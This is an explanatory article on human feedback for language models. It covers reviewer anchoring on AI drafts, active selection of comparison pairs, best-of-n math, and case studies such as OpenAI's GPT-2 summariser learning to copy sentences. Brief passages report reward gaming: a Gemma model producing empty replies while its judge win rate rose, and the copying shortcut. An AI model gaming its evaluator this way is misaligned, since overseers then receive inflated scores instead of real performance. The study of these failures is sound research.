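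At the other extreme, *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports a 97% reduction in drafting time for summaries used in applications to test new drugs. The software took 3.7 hours for one application and 2.6 for another, compared with 100 hours for writing by hand (w in the rule), which was an estimate based on past work. The measured time stops at the first complete draft, so the comparison leaves out e.

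| Study | Time with drafts | Time without drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Bartolo and colleagues, ordinary questions | 37.5 to 63.1 seconds | 57.2 seconds, timed |
| Bartolo and colleagues, questions meant to fool a model | 38.5 to 72.1 seconds | 61.5 seconds, timed |
| Schroeder and colleagues, New York excerpts | 66 to 91 seconds | 54 seconds, timed |
| Tekiroğlu and colleagues | 76 seconds | 480 seconds, from an earlier project |
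| *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* | 2.6 to 3.7 hours, first draft only | 100 hours, estimated |
| Liu and colleagues | about 42 seconds, calculated from pay | not timed |
| Yuan and colleagues | about 7 minutes per finished biography | not timed |
| Martone and colleagues | about 8 minutes | not timed |

The largest reported time savings come from studies that estimated the time for unaided writing or took it from other work. When researchers timed both unaided writing and work from drafts, the drafts saved at most a little over a third of the time and sometimes slowed people down. However, the tasks in those experiments took only about a minute. Drafts may save more time on long texts, which take hours to write unaided, but long texts also take the longest to check.

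### How drafts influence the people who review them

People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect in reviewers. When five people labelled each excerpt without help, a majority agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels, but when people saw those labels first, majorities agreed with 81% to 87% of them.

Majorities of unaided reviewers found only four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, majorities found 19, which made one of the rarest motives look fairly common. Reviewers passed simple checks of whether they understood the task about as often with the suggestions as without them, and they reported more confidence.

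Anchoring can also be hard to detect because workers who see the same suggestion agree more often, and researchers often treat agreement as a sign that labels are reliable. Just 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five workers when they worked unaided, compared with 38% when the interface had already selected those labels. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against the unaided labels, it scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A project that uses reviewed drafts to evaluate a model could overrate it in the same way, especially if that model wrote the drafts.

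The experiment used crowdworkers and questions with several reasonable answers, so experts or more factual tasks might show less anchoring. Experts can also keep a draft's wording, though. GPT-4o mini often began a sentence with some form of "it's important to recognize". Martone and colleagues found that charity workers generally cut the phrase, while fact-checkers, who had seen it less often in their other drafts, kept it more often. The simplest way to detect such effects is to have some people write without drafts. In the example where choosing takes 100 seconds and writing takes 240, writing 5% of the texts from scratch would raise the average time to only 107 seconds.

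#### Errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers miss some errors even when they are looking for them. The instructions for SynthBio asked raters to correct pronouns that didn't match a person's gender, yet Yuan and colleagues still found inconsistent pronouns in the finished biographies. They also found a biography of a Korean man who had served in the US military, which is possible but suggests that the model defaulted to details typical of American lives.

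Other errors show up only when someone counts across the whole dataset, so reading each text more carefully would not catch them. About 5.1% of the fictional people had PhDs, compared with 2% of the US population, but a rater has no reason to object to a scientist with a doctorate. Similarly, the United States accounts for 46% of the locations mentioned in WANLI, up from 26% in MultiNLI, although each mention may be sensible.

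Developers can instead change what the model generates, as Fanton and colleagues did after their four rounds. They tried four versions of the generator, each starting from the same data:

- One answered hateful messages from an outside collection.
- One received the name of the group that the message should target.
- One trained on arguments from the debate website Kialo before learning from the counter-speech pairs.
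- One combined all three changes.

Every version spread the pairs more evenly across groups and reduced the repetition rate from 8.0 to 6.0 or less. The combined version had the fewest discards, at 30%, and raised novelty from 0.74 to 0.76. But the more varied pairs needed more editing, which offset some of the time that retraining had saved. Reviewers accepted only 3% to 6% of pairs unchanged, compared with 11% in the fourth round, and editing effort rose from 0.27 to between 0.31 and 0.37.

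## Deciding which outputs people should be asked to judge

Liu and colleagues used a filter to choose which of GPT-3's drafts for WANLI people would judge. This was a simple form of active learning, an idea older than language models. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) explains that the approach is appealing because unlabelled data are often plentiful, while labels are slow and expensive to obtain. Marking the words in a speech recording can take ten times the recording's length, and marking the individual sounds can take 400 times its length.

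### Asking about uncertain cases

Suppose a program has to learn a cut-off between 0 and 1. Numbers above the cut-off are "yes" and numbers below it are "no", and a person can label any number correctly. The best number to ask about is always the midpoint of the range where the cut-off could still lie, because either answer halves that range. Ten answers shrink the range to about a thousandth of its original width. If the numbers are picked at random instead, ten labels leave about a sixth of the original range on average, and reaching a thousandth takes about 2,000 labels. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) uses this problem to show how much a program can gain from choosing its own questions.

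Most real problems have no obvious midpoint. A common substitute is uncertainty sampling. The program trains on the labels it has, and a person then labels the case for which its prediction is closest to 50%. Settles illustrates this with 400 points from two overlapping groups. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points sorted 70% of the remaining points correctly, while one trained on 30 points chosen by uncertainty sampling sorted 90% correctly. The gain was smaller on real text. After 30 labels, a program that separated posts about baseball from posts about hockey reached 81% accuracy with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random labels.

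Choosing questions by uncertainty alone can also leave a program inaccurate. Freund and colleagues describe a program that must learn two separate cut-offs, for two equally common kinds of item. Asking about the middle of the range where a cut-off could still lie yields the same amount of information for either kind, so a rule that considers only information could ask about the first kind forever. If the program guessed the second cut-off at random, it would get about a sixth of all items wrong, however many labels it collected.

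Their remedy, query by committee, draws items at random from those the program will meet in use. For each item, the program picks two random hypotheses that fit every label so far, and asks for a label only if they disagree. Common items are drawn more often, so the program can't overlook them for long. Freund and colleagues proved that for some kinds of problem, errors fall exponentially with the number of labels, but the proof assumes that the labels contain no mistakes.

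### Asking about invented cases

A program can also construct an uncertain case instead of waiting for one to appear. Baum and Lang tested this method on artificial problems in which one neural network had to imitate another, so a computer could label any input. They later tried it on handwritten characters, with people as the labellers. Freund and colleagues recount that many of the generated images were meaningless blends of several characters, with none recognisable. A program may be least certain about a shape halfway between two letters, but such a shape has no correct label for a person to give.

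The difficulty came from using human labellers. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast. Any experiment it designed had an answer, because the yeast either grew or didn't. Choosing experiments this way cost a hundredth as much in materials as choosing them at random, and a third as much as running the cheapest ones first.

With language models, people are again asked to judge machine-made examples, but now they can usually do so. The candidates are new texts, but most are fluent and all come from the same distribution as the replies users will see. The old problem remains in a milder form, since a person may have no reason to prefer one readable candidate over another.

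### Choosing a pair from many candidates

A modern system samples several candidates for a prompt and selects two for comparison. Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs and 30 form 435, but a person typically judges only one pair. To choose that pair, the system needs a predicted score for each candidate and an estimate of how reliable the score is. A common method is to train a group of reward models, called an ensemble, on the same human choices from different random starting points. When the models agree, the existing choices are probably enough to predict which candidate people would prefer, but another label could help when they disagree.

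Take the four cat summaries again, and suppose that an ensemble of three reward models scores them. All three give 2 to A, the accurate summary, and 1 each to B and C. They disagree about D, which falsely claims that the cat fell, and give it −2, 0 and 2. The Bradley–Terry model turns these scores into predictions:

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first wins | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|
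| A against B, or A against C | 73%, 73%, 73% | 1 |
| B against C | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 |
| A against D | 98%, 88%, 50% | 2 |
| B against D, or C against D | 95%, 73%, 27% | 1 |

Different rules would select different pairs:

- **Random:** any of the six pairs, with equal probability.
- **Most uncertain:** B or C against D, where the predictions vary most.
- **Largest predicted gap:** A against D.
- **Closest to even:** B against C.

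The example shows that an outcome can be hard to predict either because people are divided or because the reward models disagree. All three models predict that people will split evenly between B and C, so one more answer about that pair would change little. But the models make conflicting predictions about B and D. If people prefer B, the third model's score for D has to be lowered, and this correction may also improve its scores for other false summaries.

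*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* combines closeness and uncertainty in one number, the margin of error on the score gap minus the estimated size of the gap. If the gap is 3 with a margin of 2, the result is −1, and people needn't be asked because the first candidate is almost certainly better. If the gap is 0.1 with a margin of 0.5, the result is 0.4, and the pair is worth asking about even though the margin is narrower.

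The paper proves that this can make a large difference in a simple case with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a very small gap, ε, and the rest have large ones. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a rule that uses only margins of error needs roughly d/ε² labels, compared with d + 1/ε² for the combined rule. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. In a test on human choices that Anthropic had already collected, the combined rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other methods. Because the choices already existed, the test did not require people to answer questions in the order the rule selected them.

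### Asking where predictions vary most

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team. The team trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a Google language model, using 200,000 prompts on subjects such as coding, writing and science. A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback, stood in for the person choosing. It scored both candidates, and the simulator then drew a winner at random using the Bradley–Terry probability, so the higher-scoring one sometimes lost.

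The system works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. The model writes 16 candidates for each prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the outcome of every possible pair.
3. The system selects the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the ensemble.
4. The simulated chooser picks a winner.
5. The system updates the reward model, the ensemble and the language model, then moves to the next batch.

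Each ensemble member combines a network that trains on people's choices with one that keeps its random starting weights. The untrained networks make the members' predictions differ. As choices accumulate, the trained networks learn to compensate, so the predictions converge for familiar kinds of text but still differ for unfamiliar ones. The members share most of the reward model's calculations, and the ensemble adds less than 5% to the reward model's parameter count.

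In one prompt, the model had to say whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Choosing between the two most similar outputs, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", would reveal almost nothing. The pair that varied most was "positive" and "Neutral.", and a choice there would show which sentiment the person thought was correct.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the system performed as well as a conventional one did with 200,000, measured by how often the simulated chooser preferred the trained model's replies to those of the original. This tenfold saving is the combined effect of several changes. The conventional system collected all its choices on the original model's outputs before training began, while the new one kept collecting choices as the model improved, which Ziegler and colleagues had already found to help with summaries. The new system also used a small adjustment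 to the training signal that stopped performance from collapsing partway through. A fairer test of question selection is a comparison with the team's other continuously updated system, which used random pairs from the 16 candidates. The system that selected its questions did better, but Asghari and colleagues don't say how many choices that difference represents.

The same paper's 1,000-fold gain is a projection from curves fitted to each system's results. On the extended curves, the active system does as well with one million choices as the conventional one does with one billion. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so the conventional system's curve extends to 5,000 times as many choices as the researchers could test.

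### Asking about wide gaps in quality

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine selection rules on the same candidates. They collected replies to about 60,000 prompts from 30 models, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters. Another language model, Qwen 3 235B, scored the replies from 1 to 5 for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The researchers then used each rule's pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to train an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO.

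The table shows five of the rules. The gains are relative to an average of 0.506 on four tests for the language model and 0.290 on one test for the reward model.

| Rule | Average score of winner | Average score of loser | Language model's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely best | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
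| Largest gap, with random draws | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest gap, best case | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The two gap rules allow for uncertainty differently. One draws a plausible score for each candidate from within its margin of error and picks the candidate with the highest score, then draws new scores and picks the candidate with the lowest. The other picks the pair that would have the widest gap if the better candidate's score were at the top of its margin of error and the worse candidate's score were at the bottom.

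The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either gap rule than with 60,000 random ones, which is the basis for the claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs, only a third fewer than the full dataset, to match training on all of it without active selection. Their advantage over random selection also looks unreliable. When Melikidze and colleagues reran the gap rules with five random seeds, the language models still gained more than 0.1 on average, but the reward models gained 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as with random pairs in the main comparison.

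The "most uncertain" rule tended to select replies from small, older models because their quality varied unpredictably. Even the winning replies were mediocre, so the rule did worse than random selection for the language model. Choosing two likely winners gave DPO little contrast to learn from, because both replies were good.

One of the best results came from an existing method that needs no judgements. It pairs replies from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with replies from a 0.6-billion-parameter one and assumes that the larger model's reply is better. This raised the language model's average by 0.137, slightly more than either gap rule. However, it produced the weakest reward model, with a gain of 0.100, and worked much less well with two alternatives to DPO. Developers who already know which of two sources is better may be able to get pairs with a wide gap without asking people to judge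 them.

The method needs fewer labels but more computing, because the system writes 30 replies to every prompt and discards 28. The project used about 200,000 GPU hours, although that includes failed experiments and judge scores for every candidate, which a practical version wouldn't need.

### Little or no gain over random pairs

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection over random selection. They trained four models with up to seven billion parameters, and the current version of each model generated new candidates throughout training. Their active selection rule came from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. It first selects prompts for which the model assigns low average probability to its own replies, which suggests that it could answer in many different ways. Among those prompts, it selects the pairs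 of replies with the largest difference in score. The model itself provides the scores, so the rule doesn't require a separate reward model.

The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5. With GPT-5 as the judge, the trained seven-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the paper's 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but random selection was ahead in all six combinations that used a GPT-5 model as the judge.

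Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One complete cycle of generating candidates, selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time matters when a cheap model supplies the labels, but three minutes of computing could add little to the total cost if experts did the judging.

The clearest benefit of active selection was that it prevented some large drops in performance. On a task about harmless replies, Gemma-2B, a small and relatively weak model, lost an average of 9.6 points on general tests after random selection with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, its scores barely changed. Each average comes from three runs, and results varied enormously between runs, which suggests that random selection badly damaged the model in some runs but not in others. Active selection didn't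 reliably prevent losses, though. On a general instruction task with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

Without those general tests, the failures could have looked like successes. In one example, Gemma-2B eventually returned only empty replies, while its win rate with the judge rose above 70%.

### Why the studies disagree

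Much of the disagreement comes from the different baselines. Asghari and colleagues get their tenfold figure by comparing against a system that never collected choices on the improved model's outputs. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, random selection did collect those choices, so active selection had less room to improve on it.

The candidate pools also differ. The 30 models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* included some very weak ones, and the best and worst replies to a prompt averaged 4.9 and 1.6 out of 5. Many pairs in such a pool have the wide gaps that some rules select for. Replies from a single model tend to be more alike, so a random pair may be nearly as useful as a selected one.

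A selection rule cannot pick a good reply that the model never wrote. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore change how the model generates replies. Their method tracks which kinds of reply past comparisons have covered and adds a training bonus that encourages the model to explore other kinds. This is closer to the early work on invented queries, but people still judge ordinary replies that they can read.

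The most puzzling conflict is over uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues got good results by asking for judgements on the pairs where predictions varied most, but in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze and colleagues found that a very similar rule did worse than random selection. The difference probably comes from how the pairs were used. Melikidze and colleagues trained the language model directly on the judged pairs. Asghari and colleagues used theirs to improve a reward model, which then scored new candidates, and they updated the language model mostly on pairs with one high and one low predicted score. Their system could therefore learn from uncertain pairs without making the language model imitate mediocre winners. They also tried updating the language model without a reward model, but could not get competitive results.

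This may also explain why *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends asking people to judge near-ties, while *ActiveUltraFeedback* recommends pairs with a wide gap in quality. The first aims to predict people's choices correctly, and a reward model is most likely to be wrong about near-ties. The second mainly aims to improve the model that writes the outputs, and a pair with a clear contrast between good and bad is a better training example.

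The studies also measure success differently. The tenfold saving was measured by win rate, as judged by the same simulator that supplied the training choices. Melikidze and colleagues used outside tests, but the largest part of the gap rules' advantage came from AlpacaEval 2, which also uses a model to judge replies. Oh and colleagues checked general ability as well as win rate, and found that each selection method sometimes led on one measure and lost on the other.

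### What a trial with people would have to show

All three studies used models as judges, which are imperfect substitutes for people. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, for example, agreed with human annotators on 62.7% of comparisons from AlpacaEval. These judges also don't get tired, skim long replies or take longer over hard questions. In the DeepMind study, the simulator's mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also the formula the reward model is based on.

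Human mistakes could change which questions are worth asking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one answer provides about a score gap is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first candidate wins. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.105 for a pair with a gap of 2, where p is 88%. Now suppose that people answer a fraction λ of the even pairs by clicking at random, because they can't see a difference. The information from an even pair falls to

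0.25 × (1 − λ)²

Once λ passes about 35%, the even pair becomes less informative than the easy one, assuming that people still answer the easy one carefully.

Hard questions may also take longer. Workers in the experiment by Bartolo and colleagues slowed down when the system suggested questions that another model answered with low confidence. If active selection halved the number of judgements but each took 25% longer, the total time people spent judging would fall by 37.5% instead of 50%.

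A convincing trial would randomly assign choosers to active or random selection, with the same candidate pool and the same training method in both groups. It would need to:

- record hours and pay as well as the number of judgements, and count the extra computing;
- repeat some pairs, to measure how consistently people answer the questions that each rule selects;
- have different people compare the finished models on randomly chosen prompts;
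- test general abilities, and repeat the training enough times to detect occasional collapses.

To be worthwhile, active selection would have to produce an equally good model at a lower total cost. Using fewer labels wouldn't be enough on its own, and neither would a higher score from the reward model used in choosing the questions.

### Selected data are not a representative sample

Even when active selection works, the outputs it selects are not a representative sample of what the model writes. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, replies averaged 4.0 out of 5 in the random pairs, 3.4 in the "most uncertain" pairs, and 4.7 in the pairs of likely winners. All came from the same 30 models answering the same prompts, so estimating the models' quality from the selected pairs would give a different answer for each selection rule.

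The same distortion affects estimates of how common a problem is. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 replies contain doubtful medical advice, and a system that selects replies whose ratings are hard to predict includes 40 of them among the 100 it sends to people. Doubtful advice then makes up 40% of the labelled data but 5% of the output. The labels may be excellent for training a reward model to judge medical advice, but they would make the problem look eight times as common as it is. They could also be poor data for training only on the preferred replies, since the better of two weak replies may be worse than the model's average reply.

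Weighting can correct the distortion if the system selects at random with known probabilities. A reply with a 5% chance of selection would then count 20 times as much as one that the system was certain to select. This doesn't work for rules that always take the top-ranked pair, because most pairs have no chance of selection and weighting the selected pairs can't make up for the missing ones.

Standard margins of error assume that earlier answers didn't influence which questions came next, but in active selection they do. In one of the algorithms in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, people therefore answer all the selected questions a second time, and the final reward model is fitted only to the new answers. This makes the margins of error valid again but requires many more labels.

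A precaution that needs fewer judgements is to collect some on randomly chosen outputs and use them only for evaluation. If active selection reduced the number of training labels from 10,000 to 5,000, collecting another 500 for evaluation would lower the saving in labels from 50% to 45%.

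## What one round of training on chosen outputs does to a model

The simplest way to use people's choices is to fine-tune the model on the winners alone. If the training worked perfectly, the new model would write each text as often as that text had won. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, but a text can win only if it appears among the model's candidates. This training therefore changes how often the model writes texts that were among the candidates, but adds none that were too rare to appear there. New material enters only when people edit candidates, write their own texts or bring in candidates from another model.

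Real training is less exact than this. Training a model on the chosen outputs for one prompt also changes its replies to other prompts, for which nobody chose outputs. The calculations that follow describe the intended result of training, and a real model may fall short of it or overshoot.

### Picking the best of n

Take a chooser who always picks the best of n candidates. The winner falls outside the top tenth of the model's output only if all n candidates do, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. Therefore

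share of winners from the top tenth = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

When people pick the best of four candidates, the share of texts from the top 10% of the model's outputs rises from 10% to 34%. A text from the bottom half wins only if all four candidates come from the bottom half, which happens 6% of the time. Most of the benefit of a best-of-four round comes from removing bad answers.

The same reasoning works for any single text. Let u be the fraction of the model's output that is worse than it. The text wins if the other n − 1 candidates are all worse, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and it could be any one of the n candidates. Its probability is therefore multiplied by

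n × uⁿ⁻¹

For n = 4, this factor is 4 for the best text and 0.5 for a text of median quality. Texts in roughly the best 37% become more common, and all others become rarer. The factor can't exceed n, so if the model writes a brilliant answer once in a thousand attempts before training, it will write it at most four times in a thousand afterward.

The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners, or ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). Among winners the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

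KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| Candidates | Winners from the top tenth | KL divergence | Chance that a winner beats a fresh text from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0.19 nats | 67% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 81% | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 3.17 nats | 98% |

These figures assume that the chooser ranks texts consistently and without ties, and that the same text almost never appears twice among the candidates. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the model's most likely reply. If that reply has a probability of 0.1%, the error for n = 4 is at most 0.024 nats, so the formula works well for long texts.

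The formula ln n − (n − 1)/n overestimates how far a best-of-n round moves a model when answers are short. Suppose a model says "yes" and "no" equally often, and "yes" is better. After a best-of-four round it would say "yes" 94% of the time, a divergence of 0.46 nats from the original model, while the formula gives 0.64. As Beirami and colleagues point out for a case like this, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

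### When the chooser makes mistakes

Real choosers often disagree about which candidate is best. Suppose that a person picks the best of four candidates with probability s and otherwise clicks at random. Two people then agree whenever both pick the best, and a quarter of the time otherwise:

agreement = s₁s₂ + (1 − s₁s₂)/4

The researchers on OpenAI's GPT-2 project agreed with one another about 60% of the time, which implies an s of about 68%. They agreed with the hired labelers on 46% of the Reddit summaries, which implies an s of about 41% for the labelers.

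A noisy chooser picks an output from the top tenth with probability 0.34s + 0.10(1 − s). That is 27% for the researchers and 20% for the labelers, compared with 34% for a perfect chooser. The KL divergence is about 0.10 nats for the labelers, compared with 0.64 for a perfect chooser. Random mistakes therefore slow the change without altering its direction. Offering the labelers 16 candidates would raise the top-tenth share to 39% if they chose just as carefully, but they would have four times as much to read.

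The estimate is rough. People are most likely to confuse candidates that are close in quality, and those mistakes do less harm than random clicks. Some disagreement also reflects different standards. Labelers in a follow-up project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more consistent, agreeing on 71% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Under the same assumptions, s is about 64% there, although choosing between two summaries is presumably easier than choosing among four.

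### What training on winners leaves out

Training only on the chosen output discards the outputs it was chosen over. If every summary of the post about the cat had been false, the model would still have learned to copy the least false one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the choice only as evidence that one text is better than another, so a mediocre chosen text does less damage when the rejected text is much worse.

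| Method | What it keeps | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Winners only | The winning text | Ordinary fine-tuning of one model |
| DPO | The winning and losing texts, and which won | A frozen second copy of the model |
| Reward model with reinforcement learning | A score for any new text | A separate reward model, and new samples throughout training |

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an ideal result too, which Ziegler and colleagues give as

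new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. This is again a reweighting, since a text with zero probability stays at zero, but the factor has no fixed limit like the n in best-of-n. In the GPT-2 style tasks, the researchers let the model move 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive tone. By the best-of-n formula, a person would have to pick the best of at least 1,100 candidates to move a model 6 nats, and the best of at least 60,000 to move it 10. The labelers had made only 5,000 four-way choices for each task, and the reward model supplied the rest of the judgements.

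Reinforcement learning can move a model so far that errors also become more dangerous. OpenAI describes a coding mistake that flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so overnight the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English. Fine-tuning on chosen outputs can't fail in quite this way, because the model only learns to imitate texts that somebody preferred.

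#### A test of learning from failures

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared training with and without the rejected answers on arithmetic puzzles, where a program judged the answers instead of people. In each puzzle, the model has to filter and transform a range of whole numbers to get a single result. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion parameters and comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

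For winners-only training, the model made 192 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, or 19,200 in total, and Chaudhry fine-tuned on the correct ones. The other method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The current model makes eight attempts at a puzzle, and training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. GRPO also used 19,200 attempts, spread over 300 steps.

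| Training puzzles | Accuracy, winners only | Accuracy, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Those the original model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The original model scored 67.3%, so winners-only training barely changed its accuracy when it gave its most likely answer. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Chaudhry tried 27 winners-only configurations and used a single existing recipe for GRPO. When the model sampled its answers at random, winners-only training raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But a control run that rewarded answers for their format, whether or not they were correct, raised accuracy to 60%.

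Easy puzzles dominated the winners-only data, which was one of its weaknesses. Hard puzzles made up 34 of the mixed set's 100 but produced only 595 of the 7,961 correct attempts, and five puzzles produced none. A chooser who picks one winner per prompt would avoid this imbalance but would sometimes pick a wrong answer.

Learning from failures can't account for the whole 8-to-11-point gap, because GRPO also drew new attempts from the improving model at every step and used a higher learning rate. When Chaudhry let winners-only training draw fresh attempts over three rounds, it recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap, though that gain was close to the variation between machines. The paper also cites two studies from 2025. Xiong and colleagues found that training only on successes nearly matched GRPO. They used about 860,000 problems and sampled from the current model at every iteration. Zhu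 and colleagues found that only penalising wrong answers often matched GRPO. Failures contain useful information, but how much they add seems to depend on how fresh and varied the successes are.

Neither method taught the model to solve puzzles it couldn't already solve. With 64 attempts per puzzle, the original model solved 98 of the first 100 test puzzles, and the GRPO versions solved about 96. But GRPO raised the average accuracy of a single sampled attempt from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. This is the expected result of reweighting, which makes the model regularly solve puzzles it used to solve only occasionally.

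### OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment

The GPT-2 project shows what happens when people choose outputs by a different standard from the one the researchers had in mind. Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They trained each of the main summarising models using RLHF with 60,000 human choices among four summaries. They collected many of these choices as GPT-2 improved, and retrained the reward model 19 times during that process.

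The labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 91% of the time on news. They also preferred them to summaries written by people, 96% and 84% of the time. But when the alternative was a copy of the text's first three sentences, they preferred the copy 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

The trained model had learned to copy. OpenAI's figures show how much, and the researchers also checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy:

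| Version | Sentences copied from Reddit posts | Sentences copied from news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on choices | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries, then choices | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

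A sentence copied from an article is usually true, and labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none against copying. That alone doesn't explain why they preferred copied text to human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the main point. OpenAI concluded that labelers wanted to work fast, and that checking whether a summary was copied is much faster than checking whether it is good. The team didn't notice the problem in time, partly because collecting choices during training left little room for quality control.

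The experiment also fits the reweighting account. A small share of the original model's sentences were already copied, and training multiplied that share by about 19 on Reddit and 12 on news. One best-of-four round could have multiplied it by about four at most. The trained model usually skipped useless openings. It copied the first three words of Reddit posts 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% when the post began with a word like "hi" or "okay". The original model never copied such openings, so the trained model may not have learned to skip them from the labelers.

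A shortcut that most labelers share is worse than random error, because random mistakes partly cancel out over 60,000 choices, while a shared shortcut becomes easier for the reward model to learn. Labelers don't always share a shortcut, however. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a simple measure of copying matched the labelers' choices only 56% of the time, barely above chance.

#### Choosing only among the original model's outputs

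The team also tried collecting all 60,000 choices on summaries from the original GPT-2. OpenAI reports that this approach "performed poorly", and the resulting model often wrote inaccurate summaries. This may be because the labelers often had no accurate summary to choose. If one in five of the original model's summaries was accurate, as in the accuracy check, and accuracy varied independently among the four candidates, about 41% of the sets contained no accurate summary.

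The size of the disadvantage is uncertain. Ziegler and colleagues report a 71% preference for continued collection on Reddit posts in their introduction, but 64% in their results table, which also gives 65% for news. They warn that their training runs varied considerably and that a gap they saw in automatic scores might be mostly noise. More choices didn't always help. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 choices lost to the one trained on 30,000 in 60% of comparisons.

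### FeedME and the mistaken explanation for text-davinci-002

OpenAI later used a method much closer to training on winners alone, which it called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". OpenAI's *Model index for researchers* describes it as fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

Unlike a best-of-four choice, a fixed standard can reject every candidate for a prompt. This avoids training the model on the best of a bad set, but it may also leave hard prompts with no examples. A fixed standard can also be a much stronger filter. Keeping a fraction a of a model's outputs moves the distribution by ln(1/a) nats. If one output in ten earned a 7, the distribution would move 2.3 nats, more than three times as far as with best-of-four.

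#### The favourite number

Text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3, was one of the models OpenAI trained with FeedME. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the London AI safety company Conjecture, documented how little its answers varied. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, explaining that there was no one answer.

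Changing the temperature didn't restore the variety. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became incoherent. When part of a reply was rewritten and the model continued from there, it often returned to the same ending, once word for word.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed the collapse to RLHF in its title, but text-davinci-002 had not had RLHF training. The attribution had seemed reasonable because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations followed by RLHF. Users assumed that the InstructGPT models available through OpenAI's service had gone through both stages. Few people noticed a side note on OpenAI's website saying that those models used a "similar but slightly different" method. After several sources told the post's author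 that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF, he added a correction and changed the title. OpenAI's model index confirmed that it was a FeedME model and that its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning.

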